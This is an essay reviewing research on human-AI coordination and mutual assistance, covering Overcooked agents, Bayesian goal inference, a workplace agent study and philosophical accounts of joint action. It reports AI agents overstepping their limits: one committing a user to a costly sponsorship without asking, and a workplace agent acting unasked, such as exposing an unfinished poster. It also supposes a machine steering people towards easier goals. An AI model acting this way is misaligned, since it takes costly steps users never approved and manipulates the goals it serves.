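Models of mutual assistance often assume that partners move at about the same pace, have similar habits, and expect each other to notice a favour, as two people sharing a kitchen do. A machine may violate any of these assumptions. But when a team with a machine does badly, the cause may be that particular machine's design. Most of the machines in the experiments below have no explicit model of their partner, so their failures are evidence against agents that lack one. Evidence against Bayesian partner models would have to come from a machine that uses one and still fails.

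### Similar behaviour

A machine that expects perfect play does no worse when an opponent makes a mistake, but it can do much worse when a teammate does. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) give an example in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. A machine chooses the option that would earn the team 8 points if the person also chose well, but the person chooses badly and the team gets 1 point, the worst possible result.

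Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of *Overcooked* that has since become the standard test. They recorded pairs of people making onion soup in five kitchens and trained a network on half the recordings to imitate human play. One agent practised with this network, while others practised with copies of themselves or with a population of artificial partners. A second network, trained to imitate the other half of the recordings, stood in for a person in the tests. The agents that had never practised with human-like play did far worse with this stand-in than with their usual partners.

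Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one of three agents. The agent that had practised with the human imitation earned significantly more overall than the other two. However, its lead was smaller than in simulation, and in two kitchens it only matched the better of the other agents. The researchers suspect that people learned to work around the other agents' habits, which the imitation could not do. In one kitchen, for example, self-play agents used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other.

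These results are evidence against agents that act as if their partner were a copy of themselves. In two of the kitchens, Carroll and colleagues also tested a planner that used an explicit model of its partner to predict the partner's moves. The planner did well with an exact model, but it got stuck in loops and did much worse with the imitation trained on the other half of the recordings. An explicit model can therefore do harm even when it is trained on the same kind of players in the same kitchen.

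That planner used a single model that allowed for no randomness, and never revised it. A Bayesian agent would consider more than one model. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.9 to a partner who steps aside 95% of the time and 0.1 to one who stands firm 95% of the time. After one collision, the probability of the first kind of partner falls to 0.32, and after two it falls to 0.02. The planner's failure is therefore evidence against relying on one fixed model, but less clearly evidence against inference over several models.

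Later researchers have mostly tried to give agents more varied practice. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) used a generative model of partners that can combine simulated play with small amounts of human data. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) added adversarial training and tested the result with 40 people. Tests with real people matter because imitations trained on Carroll and colleagues' recordings do not cover the full range of human play, as *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) reports.

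Carroll and colleagues had also predicted that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens, and in 2025 Jha and colleagues found that it did. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the kitchens and the partners. They trained several agents in self-play across many computer-generated kitchens, and saved copies from early, middle and late in training as partners of different skill. A new agent then practised with all of these partners and had to predict the next state of the kitchen, which depends partly on its partner's next action.

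Seventy-three people played with this agent and five others in two kitchens that it had never seen. It earned more than the others, four of which had trained in those kitchens, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. It had learned without recordings of people, which weakens the case that an agent needs human data. The result doesn't settle the question, because none of the other five agents had learned from human data either.

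Zhang and colleagues could predict a partner's skill from the network's internal state, and their predictions became more accurate during an episode. The agent tended to put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was skilled, leaving the partner to add the next one. With a weaker partner, it more often finished filling the other pot so that at least one soup would cook. The network seems to have acquired something like a posterior over kinds of partner, as did the networks that learned their partners' strengths in simulation. Zhang and colleagues found that it represented a partner's broad skill but not their specific intentions, so it does not replace goal inference.

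### Similar timing

A program can choose a new move at every frame of a video game, much faster than a person can. In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez took an *Overcooked* agent trained by self-play and changed only its speed, keeping its policy fixed. Ninety-one people played 20 episodes with it at its native speed of one decision per frame, and another 85 played with a slowed version whose pauses matched those of human players. For comparison, 62 pairs of people played together, as did pairs of agents.

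The researchers divided the number of soups the mixed teams delivered by the number delivered by the better of the two uniform teams (all human or all AI). A score above 1 would mean that the mixed teams did better than both uniform teams. The score was 0.13 at native speed and 0.75 at human speed.

The increase overstates the benefit of matching speeds, because part of it comes from a lower standard of comparison. At the agents' native speed, pairs of agents scored highest, and slowing them down reduced their score to the level of the human pairs. The mixed teams delivered fewer soups than the human pairs at both speeds, and Roessling and colleagues conclude that matching the speeds did not improve overall team performance. The human pairs may also look better than typical pairs would, because the researchers excluded 102 of the 226 people recruited for them, for reasons such as missing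 data or inactivity, but only 34 of the 210 recruited to play with the agent.

Speed had a clearer effect on who did what. At native speed, people did more of every job than the agent did. At human speed, the work was more evenly balanced, with the agent concentrating on onions and people doing more of the plating and serving.

Roessling and colleagues point out that the agent had trained only with partners as fast as itself, so it had never encountered one as slow as a normal human. An agent trained with slow partners might cope with human partners even when running at full speed. The result is therefore evidence against this self-play policy, which had no model of how quickly its partner acts.

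A Bayesian agent could make a similar mistake. Suppose that the cook in the tea-and-coffee kitchen can also stand still, at the same penalty of 1 as a step, and that a cook who wants neither drink can stand still for free. At β = 1, a cook who wants a drink stands still with probability 0.245, and one who wants neither with probability 0.576. A machine starts with a probability of 0.9 that the cook wants a drink, and updates it at every frame. If the cook needs five frames to react before taking a first step, the machine counts one slow decision as five separate decisions to do nothing, and its probability falls to 0.11. Modeling the person's reaction time would fix this, but no experiment appears to have run a goal-inferring machine at different speeds with human partners.

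### Help that depends on the other's contribution

A team can score well even if its members ignore each other. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how much each player's work depended on the other's. They describe each action by its preconditions (what must be true before it) and its effects. Two actions by different players are interdependent if an effect of one satisfies a precondition of the other. For example, when Ann puts an onion on the counter and Ben picks it up, Ann is the giver and Ben is the receiver.

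Some exchanges, such as passing an onion back and forth, achieve nothing. An exchange counts as constructive only if the object eventually contributes to the goal, the giver does not get it back in the same state, and the receiver had not held it in that state before. An onion that goes from Ann to Ben and then into a finished soup meets all three conditions.

The researchers recruited 36 students to play with four agents, all trained with populations of artificial partners. In one kitchen, a barrier meant that players had to pass things across to cook. In the other, players could pass onions over a counter to save walking, but each could also make soup alone. The table gives the averages. An "offer" is an object that the person put where the agent could take it.

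| Agent | Score, passing optional | Constructive exchanges | Offers not taken | Score, passing required | Constructive exchanges | Offers not taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

Where the kitchen layout required cooperation, high-scoring teams did cooperate, and the correlation between score and constructive exchanges was 0.81. Where passing was optional, the correlation was only 0.19. For example, the best team with the MEP agent scored 80 with an average of about 1.3 constructive exchanges.

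The share of offers not taken probably exaggerates the failure. The measure counts any onion on the counter as a possible offer, even if the person only wanted to free their hands. Agents left more than a third of these objects even in the kitchen where nobody could cook without them. The study also did not test pairs of people, so it does not show that people would have accepted more offers from each other.

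An agent can also have a good reason to work alone. Passing onions is more efficient if both players do their part, but putting an onion on the counter is wasted effort if nobody collects it, so an agent that doubts its partner may do better to carry the onion itself. Such doubt is harder to justify in another test, where a scripted partner kept putting onions on the counter. Two of the agents never used an offered onion, and the other two ignored 76% and 89% of the offers. An agent that updated its beliefs about its partner should have learned to expect this help. This is again evidence against agents that do not learn about their partner during play, and a person who reasoned like a Bayesian Reciprocator would soon stop helping them.

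Biswas and colleagues also tried adding 0.3 times the number of constructive exchanges to the reward during training. Agents learned to exchange more objects, and their scores stayed about the same. These were preliminary tests without human partners, so it is unknown whether people would find the extra exchanges helpful.

### Adaptation on both sides

People change their behaviour as they learn about a partner, while most artificial practice partners do not. An agent trained with fixed partners may never learn that its own actions will change what the other player does. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, addressed this by training agents in levels, following the structure of the interactive POMDP:

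1. Level-0 agents follow fixed policies, such as always making the same salad.
2. Level-1 agents practise with the level-0 agents and learn to adapt to them.
3. The level-2 agent practises with level-1 agents, which no longer learn between episodes but still adapt during play.

In one version of *Overcooked*, two players choose among three salads without talking. Each salad needs one ingredient from each player's side, so they fail unless they choose the same one. Level-1 agents learned to wait to see which salad their partner would make. The level-2 agent learned to commit first and did so in 80% of episodes. Its partner usually followed.

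With unfamiliar level-1 partners, the agent succeeded in 82% of episodes, while the same kind of network trained only with fixed partners succeeded in 63%. Nested training also improved all five other designs the researchers tried. Agents that had trained together succeeded every time with their original partner but only 19% of the time with others. They had developed private conventions, like those in Fisac and colleagues' coloured-button example.

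All of those partners were simulated, and they adapted exactly as the agent had learned to predict. Biswas and colleagues then tested the level-2 agent with 25 people, who each played two rounds of five episodes with it and two with PACE, an agent trained to identify its partner's type. Teams with the level-2 agent delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for teams with PACE. Within a round, the level-2 agent's teams improved from one episode to the next, while PACE's teams did not. People also rated the level-2 agent as more adaptive.

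The researchers attribute the improvement to the agent adapting to the person, but people may have learned to follow an agent that committed early. An agent that promptly started the same salad every time would have been a useful comparison. Also, PACE had trained only with fixed partners, and in simulation its success rose from 56% to 83% with nested training. The human test therefore mainly compares ways of training and provides little evidence about whether one design models its partner better.

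The result supports the structure of the interactive POMDP, because practising with partners that adapt helped. It gives less support to Bayesian updating, because the network learned its responses without computing explicit beliefs. The result also depends on the two players being at suitable levels. Two people who both wait, or both insist on leading, need some other way to decide who leads, as in Mu and colleagues' coordination games. Both players in this kitchen wanted any finished salad, and Biswas and colleagues leave hidden goals to future work. The experiment therefore does not cover two partners who adapt to each other while each is also working out what the other wants.

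### Goals fixed in advance

In an assistance game, the person's goal exists before play begins and the machine has to discover it, but people who plan a trip with a chatbot may form some of their goals during the conversation. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, measured who contributes to those goals. Their method, CoTrace, represents a goal as a desired outcome plus a set of separately checkable requirements. For example, the outcome could be a day's itinerary for New York, with a rest stop after lunch as one requirement.

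A language model divides the conversation into small actions, such as making a request or setting a limit, and labels which of them led to each requirement. An action can introduce a requirement directly or prompt the other party to introduce it. For example, a chatbot's draft itinerary might prompt the user to ask for a rest because the plan looks too tiring. In manual checks, the researchers found the method more than 90% accurate.

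Across 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning, the AI made 11% to 26% of the contribution to goals. It rarely set the overall aim but supplied more of the detailed requirements, including 47% of those in data analysis. In a separate set of conversations with more autonomous agents, the AI supplied less than 6% of the data analysis requirements. The two sets involved different users and systems, so Kim and colleagues also ran a controlled simulation. Assistants supplied 43% of the requirements when they had to send a message before each tool use, and 25% when they could use tools without messaging first.

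The user's wording had an even larger effect. When the researchers told simulated users that they could be vague, the AI's share rose from 31% to 70%. A vague request leaves somebody to fill in the details, so this increase does not mean that the AI took control against anyone's wishes. The number of requirements was unrelated to the quality of the result.

People also shape each other's goals. In a small study, ten people planned one trip in pairs and another with an AI. One person's share of the goal-shaping ranged from 7% to 100% with a human partner and from 36% to 92% with the AI. The AI's influence was harder to see. Indirect influence made up 25% of the influential messages in conversations with the AI, compared with 15% in those between people. After seeing an analysis of their own conversation, nine of the ten participants noticed things they had missed.

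This is a difficulty for Bayesian models that assume a fixed goal, whoever the partner is. If the machine's action a_R can change the person's goal from g to g′, the update needs an extra term:

b′(g′) ∝ P(a_H | s, g′) × Σ P(g′ | g, a_R) × b(g)

Here b is the machine's belief before its own action, b′ is its belief after the person's next action a_H, and the sum runs over the possible earlier goals. Suppose tea and coffee start out equally likely, and the machine mentions that the coffee is fresh, which makes a third of tea-drinkers switch. The cook then steps left, towards the tea. An observer who assumes fixed goals gives tea a probability of 0.881, but the correct figure is 0.787.

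The extra term corrects the inference but does not specify what should count as help. If the machine is rewarded for satisfying whatever goal the person ends up with, it can gain by steering people towards easier goals. If it is rewarded only for the original goal, it may ignore a genuine change of mind. Kim and colleagues did not test a goal-inferring machine. The closest test was of Nakahashi and Yamada's implicit guide, which planned for people to switch targets, but both targets were on the screen from the start.

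### How people perceive their partner

Whether people help a machine may depend on whether they regard it as a partner. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two questionnaires on this in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*. The first asks how cooperative the partner was, including whether it made its aims clear and behaved predictably. The second asks whether the players felt like a team and how much each contributed.

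The researchers used them with 94 students playing *Hanabi*, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on limited hints from each other. Each student played two games with another person, two with a program that followed rules derived from human play, and two with a program trained by reinforcement learning. They gave these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 6:

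| Partner | Partner's cooperativity | Feeling of being a team | Own contribution and support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Rule-based program | 3.7 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Reinforcement-learning program | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.6 |

The cooperativity ratings of the two programs differed by 1.3 points, while those of the person and the rule-based program differed by only 0.4. Playing in a way that people could follow seems to have affected the ratings more than being human did. The students learned whether each partner was a person or a program just before rating it, so some of the 0.4-point difference may come from being told. None of the experiments in this section isolated that effect by keeping the partner's behaviour the same and changing only what people believed about it.

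The students rated their own contribution about equally high with every partner. Attig and colleagues suggest that people may generally view their own cooperation favourably, and that they cannot withhold it in *Hanabi*. Either way, such ratings cannot yet show whether people put less effort into helping a machine. The researchers have also not yet tested whether the scores predict team performance.

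How help begins may also affect how people see the helper. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, studied this with Rush Hour, a puzzle in which players slide cars out of the way to free a red one. Twenty-two people could press a button for help. Another 22 chose beforehand how long they would have to be idle before help arrived. The last 22 had no help. Each player began a puzzle with $3 and lost 1 cent per second and 5 cents for every move the helper made.

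All three groups made similar progress. People with the timer rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7 and people with the button at 4.1, but the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.097). It became statistically significant only when the researchers adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got. The type of help could have affected both, so the adjusted result is weak evidence that people prefer automatic help.

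The experiment also provides little evidence about help based on inference, because the helper searched for the shortest solution from the current position and had no model of the person. Its moves were always optimal, yet some participants found them random or pointless, and several wanted explanations. A helper that took the person's understanding into account might have chosen a slightly longer solution that was easier to follow.

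The timer did rely on one simple cue, that a long pause may mean somebody is stuck. The cue is informative, because the pause before someone used the button to ask for help was typically longer than about 92% of the other pauses in the same puzzle. But a pause can also mean that somebody is planning. In the group without help, 10 of the 12 people who planned their moves systematically said they would want help only on request, while 5 of the 9 who used trial and error preferred help after failed attempts. Luo and colleagues also found that 17 of the 22 people in this group wanted the AI to be a tool rather than a teammate.

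## AI teammates at work and the dispute over whether help can be mutual

The puzzle helper in Rush Hour acted only when a player pressed a button or a timer ran out. Some companies now place AI agents in shared chats and documents, where the agents choose when to step in and serve many people at once. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied one of these agents, Team Agent, at the large technology company where the researchers work.

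Team Agent had its own account and could read any chats, documents and code that a team shared with it. It answered requests and, without being asked, also filed bugs, scheduled meetings, wrote documents and privately coached people on how they communicated. More than 20 teams used it over five months. In June and July 2026, three researchers who had not helped build it interviewed 17 employees from 11 teams, choosing some who liked it and some who didn't. Some of their co-authors had built the agent, but they saw only the findings and anonymized quotations.

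### Help that nobody asked for

Team Agent often recognized what people were doing but misjudged what they wanted. When colleagues brainstormed in a chat, it turned their ideas into documents that nobody opened. When they debated a question, it suggested a meeting. One participant pointed out that an unwanted suggestion makes work, because someone then has to decline a meeting with a colleague. The agent treated old drafts as current and left comments all over a group of developers' documents, flagging differences between versions as errors. It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. After one person told colleagues only that a poster was going well, the agent posted a link to the unfinished poster.

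These mistakes resemble those of an observer that leaves the true goal out of the goals it considers. An agent that never considers that people may just be talking something through will take their discussion as a request. But the interviews don't show how Team Agent chose its actions. It may have inferred the right goal but underestimated the harm of interrupting, which would be a planning error.

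One of the safeguards also removed evidence about people's goals. To protect privacy, the developers kept one-to-one conversations out of Team Agent's context in group chats, so it could not draw on what people had told it privately. A participant compared this with working with a good programme manager, who hears things in private and uses them tactfully in the group.

People disagreed about what the agent was. One team gave it a name and female pronouns, while a participant from another team said that teammates are human and Team Agent was not. After an engineering lead told it to stop talking in a team-wide channel, it messaged the lead privately and asked, "as a team member", to get such feedback in private. The lead was impressed, and a colleague concluded that the agent had feelings. Another participant was alarmed when it objected to the tone of a sarcastic joke.

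Several participants thought the agent should have earned their trust by starting with easy tasks and gaining freedom gradually, as a new employee does. One had learned early on to ignore it, and another felt obliged to watch everything it did. Every team member had signed a consent form, yet one said that the agent had been "thrust upon us", and this affected their view of everything it did. The agent also had successes. It found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and the tech leads then approved the document.

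One participant described a bystander effect. When the agent reacted to a request for help, colleagues assumed that someone was dealing with the problem and stayed silent. They may have interpreted the agent's reaction as they would a person's. Suppose the probability that someone is handling a problem is 0.3, and that a colleague reacts to the request 80% of the time when handling the problem and 10% of the time otherwise. A colleague's reaction then raises the probability to 0.77. If the agent reacts equally often whether or not the problem is being handled, its reaction is no evidence, and the probability should stay at 0.3. Inverse planning by humans can therefore fail too, when they apply a model of colleagues to a machine.

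Interviews like these can establish that a kind of breakdown happens and how the people involved understood it, but not how often it happens or whether the agent saved more time than it wasted. The company's employees are unusually accustomed to experimental AI, and Qadri and colleagues did not compare their teams with teams that had no agent or had just taken on a new colleague. Participants were guessing when they said that people had begun to use the team chat less. The paper also describes such agents as inherently lacking the tacit knowledge a teammate needs. Seventeen interviews about one agent cannot support that claim, since a different design might learn a team's habits.

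Other field evidence on unrequested help is scarce. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 62 studies of people learning with AI, most of which covered a single session. The paper followed 48 students in 17 teams through a university course, with an AI agent joining each team's weekly ten-minute chat. In nine teams the agent questioned quick agreement, and in eight it drew in quiet members. Students rated the second agent less helpful than the first throughout, but called it a teammate more often. Teams with the second agent rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at the start and higher at the end, a change that a survey after the first week would have missed. The result rests on four sessions and a three-question measure of modest reliability. Because every team had an agent, it does not show whether either agent was better than none.

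This agent stepped in when a program detected a trigger, such as a member falling silent. Silence is ambiguous, like a pause in Rush Hour, because a quiet student may be shy, bored or thinking. Neither study recorded what goals the agent attributed to people or checked those goals against what they wanted. The field evidence therefore concerns how people respond to unrequested help, and almost none of it measures how well a machine infers goals.

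### Conditions for acting together

Employees who argued over whether Team Agent was a teammate had run into an old philosophical problem. Two strangers on a crowded pavement adjust to each other's movements without walking together, so acting together must require something more. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, has the most influential account of what that is. His example is a trip to Boston. According to Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, two people share an intention to travel there if they meet five conditions:

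1. Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston together.
2. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other person into the boot of a car.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together, and that each responds to what the other does along the way. Bratman calls this responding "mutual responsiveness".
4. Each will normally keep the intention if, and only if, the other does.
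5. All of this is out in the open between them.

Helping follows from these conditions. If one traveller knows that the other cannot manage the luggage, refusing to help would be irrational, because the first traveller's intention includes the other taking part. Bratman's earlier account of "shared cooperative activity" explicitly requires a commitment to mutual help and support, which *Shared Intentionality and the Cooperative Evolutionary Hypothesis* (Satne and Salice, 2020) lists as the account's sixth condition. The travellers can have different reasons for going, and they need not owe each other anything. In Bratman's example, a string quartet whose members all deny having obligations can still play together.

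The psychologist Michael Tomasello gives commitment a larger role. In *Shared Intentionality* (2025), he describes partners as having a joint goal, knowing together that they have it, and taking on separate roles. They may begin with an explicit agreement, such as "Want to?" and "Sure". The agreement entitles each partner to rebuke the other for neglecting a role or taking an unfair share. Tomasello holds that only humans form such partnerships, but other researchers think great apes may too.

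Tomasello's evidence includes experiments in which toddlers and adults pulled opposite ends of a tube to get stickers out, or played similar games. Children over 18 months protested when the adult dropped out. Satne and Salice point out that the children protested even after the task had succeeded, which Bratman's account does not predict, since a child who wanted only the outcome would no longer need a partner. On Tomasello's view, toddlers who hand an adult a dropped marker are not yet sharing a goal with the adult, because the two are not coordinating. By that standard, most of the one-way helpers in the Bayesian models would not be partners either.

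*Joint Action and Development* (Butterfill, 2012) proposes a less demanding account of joint action than Bratman's. Many psychologists believe that acting with others helps children learn to understand minds. But Bratman's conditions require intentions about other people's intentions, so a child would already need much of the understanding that joint action is supposed to teach. In Butterfill's account, two people moving a barrel into a boat share that goal if the actions of each aim at it, each can identify the other, each expects the other to act towards the goal, and each expects it to come about through both their efforts. These expectations can fall short of belief, and they concern what actions are for, not what anybody is thinking. When they coordinate what the two people do, the two are acting jointly. Coercion or a strong wish to act alone can prevent this. Butterfill presents this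 as a second kind of joint action, for tasks that need little planning, and keeps Bratman's account for the rest.

Simple machines may qualify. A Bayesian Delegation agent making a salad with a partner aims at the same outcome as its partner, can tell which cook is which, predicts what its partner will do next towards the salad, and plans for both to contribute. If the partner is a person with matching expectations, the pair seems to meet all four conditions. Butterfill does not discuss machines, but he allows that an action can have a goal without an intention behind it. Team Agent failed an easier condition when it wrote up a brainstorming session, because only it was working towards a document.

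Because the account requires so little, two drivers who both try to avoid a collision can count as acting jointly, even if one speeds up to frighten the other into braking. Butterfill accepts this, arguing that excluding such cases would make no difference to what the account explains. The larger limitation for machines is that all three accounts describe partners pursuing one outcome together. Mutual assistance also requires each partner to have a goal that the other can advance, as when Ann wants tea and Ben wants toast.

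### Whether a machine has a goal to help with

In an assistance game, the machine is rewarded only when the person's goal succeeds. Write r_H for the person's success, r_R for the machine's success at any goal of its own, and ρ for the weight each puts on the other's goal, as with Ann and Ben. Since r_R is always zero and the machine gives the person's goal full weight, this leaves

U_H = r_H + ρ × 0 = r_H

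U_R = 0 + 1 × r_H = r_H

However much the person cares about the machine, there is nothing for ρ to apply to. The person can still make the machine more effective, as by signalling in the office-supplies example, but the benefit goes to the person.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same game differently, calling the reward shared and treating teaching as part of a problem that the two players solve together. On this description, a person who teaches the machine does advance its goal, because they have the same one. The assistance game is then a form of teamwork on a shared goal that only one member knows at the start. Help runs in both directions, but the machine still has no separate goal for the person to serve.

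A workplace agent works toward the goals of the people who send it requests, though it may seem to have its own goal because the requests come from many people. One participant compared Team Agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. If Ben asks it to write up a bug and Ann supplies a missing detail, the goal she advances is Ben's, so she has helped Ben through the agent. Designers could instead give a machine its own rewards. The Bayesian Reciprocators had their own payoffs, and the mathematics does not assume that they are human. But a machine with its own rewards would sometimes have a reason to put its own goal ahead of its user's, which the assistance game was designed to avoid.

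People do things for machines that look like help. One team at the technology company gave Team Agent low-stakes tasks in its own chat, where members could correct its mistakes. People who built houses with AssistanceZero corrected its wrong blocks. However, a participant told Qadri and colleagues that people take the time to explain things to a junior colleague but expect an agent to "bring value" already. Others moved sensitive conversations to places the agent could not see.

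Most of this effort probably serves the person's own ends, since someone who corrects a summary wants a better summary. Whether it still counts as help depends on a distinction in *Helping Others in Interaction* (Salice and Satne, 2020). If Alba and Simon are writing a paper together, Alba might repair a flaw in Simon's argument in order to finish the paper. She knows that this also solves Simon's problem, but she need not intend that. Salice and Satne call this indirect help. It becomes direct if she also intends to contribute to his goal. They argue that Bratman's conditions commit partners only to indirect help, and that direct help requires something more, such as affection for Simon or a sense of acting as one group.

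If indirect help counts between Alba and Simon, a person who corrects a machine out of self-interest is not disqualified by that motive. Simon, however, has a goal of his own, which Alba's repair advances whether or not she cares about it. The doubt about mutual assistance with a machine is therefore mainly about whether the machine has a goal of its own, and much less about the person's motive.

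Motive still matters for predicting what people will do, because indirect help should stop when it no longer benefits the helper. An experiment could ask people to correct an agent they will never use again and compare their responses with how they treat a departing colleague. None of the field evidence separates the two kinds of help in this way.

### Illusion and partnership

In *Acting with AI*, a legal paper on liability for harm caused by AI agents, Yao (2026) argues that agents create a "functional illusion" of shared cooperative activity. They adjust to feedback, break a user's goal into steps and keep track of a long conversation, so they behave much like a partner who meets Bratman's conditions. But in Yao's view they do not form intentions about what "we" will do, cannot commit themselves to anything and cannot take part in common knowledge. People who mistake this resemblance for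 actual cooperation delegate too much and check too little.

One of Yao's cases comes from a March 2026 newspaper report. A man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The man and the agent had the same goal, but the sponsorship was never part of a shared plan. A helper that weighed the harm of a wrong guess, as the helper choosing between two tins does, would have asked him before agreeing.

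Critics could use Yao's proposed legal standard against Yao's own argument. It would require an agent to describe any high-risk step and wait for confirmation, show how uncertain it is, check regularly that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep a log. Yao presents the first three requirements as ways to enforce Bratman's conditions. An agent that met them would have plans that fit with its user's, respond to changes and act openly. Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient, not necessary, and allows that other psychological mechanisms could serve the same function. If that function is what matters, it is hard to say what would still be illusory about such an agent. Yao's denial that agents have the right intentions also relies on a citation from 2004, long before current systems.

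A supporter of Yao could reply that a confirmation box commits the developer, not the agent. On Tomasello's account, partners can hold each other to what they agreed. Team Agent's private message to the engineering lead was worded as a rebuke, but as one participant remarked, an agent cannot reject you. The objection is strong on liability, because a court needs someone who can answer for the harm. It is weaker against the Bayesian models, which predict whether two partners' actions will fit together, not who is to blame if they don't.

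Collins, Wong and colleagues, in *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines*, ask whether partnership depends on each side assuming that the other is a person with their own agency who keeps choosing to continue. They leave this question open, and better coordination would not resolve it. They also point out that models such as Bayesian Delegation are designed to finish one shared task as fast as possible, while long-term collaborators care about fairness, learning and enjoyment. For example, a cook who wants to learn to chop gets little from a partner who always does the chopping.

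The models do have a gap concerning long-term aims, but the suggestion about agency is harder to apply to mutual assistance. Two employees whose manager puts them on the same project can help each other even though they did not choose each other and might leave if they could. Free choice may help make a partnership worth having without being necessary for mutual help. It also matters whether the assumption of personhood has to be true. If assuming it were enough, the team that gave Team Agent a name and pronouns would have gained a partner, and Yao's illusion would be real. If the assumption has to be true, interviews about how people see their agents cannot establish whether those agents are partners.

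### The case for explicit models of people

An agent that acts unasked needs some way of estimating what people want, whether or not it counts as a partner. In *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence*, Tan proposes assistants that keep a posterior over a user's goals, update it from actions and words, and plan with an explicit model of the world. Tan, who published the work on short-sighted planners and CLIPS as Zhi-Xuan, argues that such assistants would be more reliable than those built on language models alone and would need far less data and computation. The traditional objection is that this kind of inference is too slow. Tan replies that the 2020 method for short-sighted planners was already 100 to 1,000 times as fast as earlier ones.

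The proposal also covers norms and roles, which Tan says most research on social reasoning in AI has neglected by focusing on individual minds. Team Agent's record supports the emphasis on norms and roles. It would have avoided several of its worst mistakes if it had known that drafts go out of date, that vice-presidents do not fix bugs and that people dislike showing unfinished work, even if it had been no better at estimating anyone's goal.

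Part of the case is dated. The 2025 proposal relies on evidence that language models plan badly and reason poorly about other minds, but agents built on newer models now carry out long workflows, so their weaknesses need fresh tests. A more lasting objection is that explicit models of partners are laborious to write. Mirsky and colleagues, who favour such models, acknowledge that specifying them has historically taken substantial engineering. An office may have more unwritten rules than anyone can list. One participant in the workplace study said that even the engineers could not always tell which information they should share widely.

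Mirsky and colleagues recommend having a language model propose interpretations of what people say and do, and keeping a separate record of whose goal or belief each one describes, what supports it, how certain it is and whether it is still current. CLIPS already works partly this way, so the disagreement is mostly over how much to leave to the language model. The record can be only as good as the interpretations it receives, and Mirsky and colleagues warn that formal guarantees may fail when the system misinterprets language. A workplace trial could test the idea by giving some teams an agent like Team Agent and others the same agent with the record added, then asking people after each unrequested action whether it was what they wanted.
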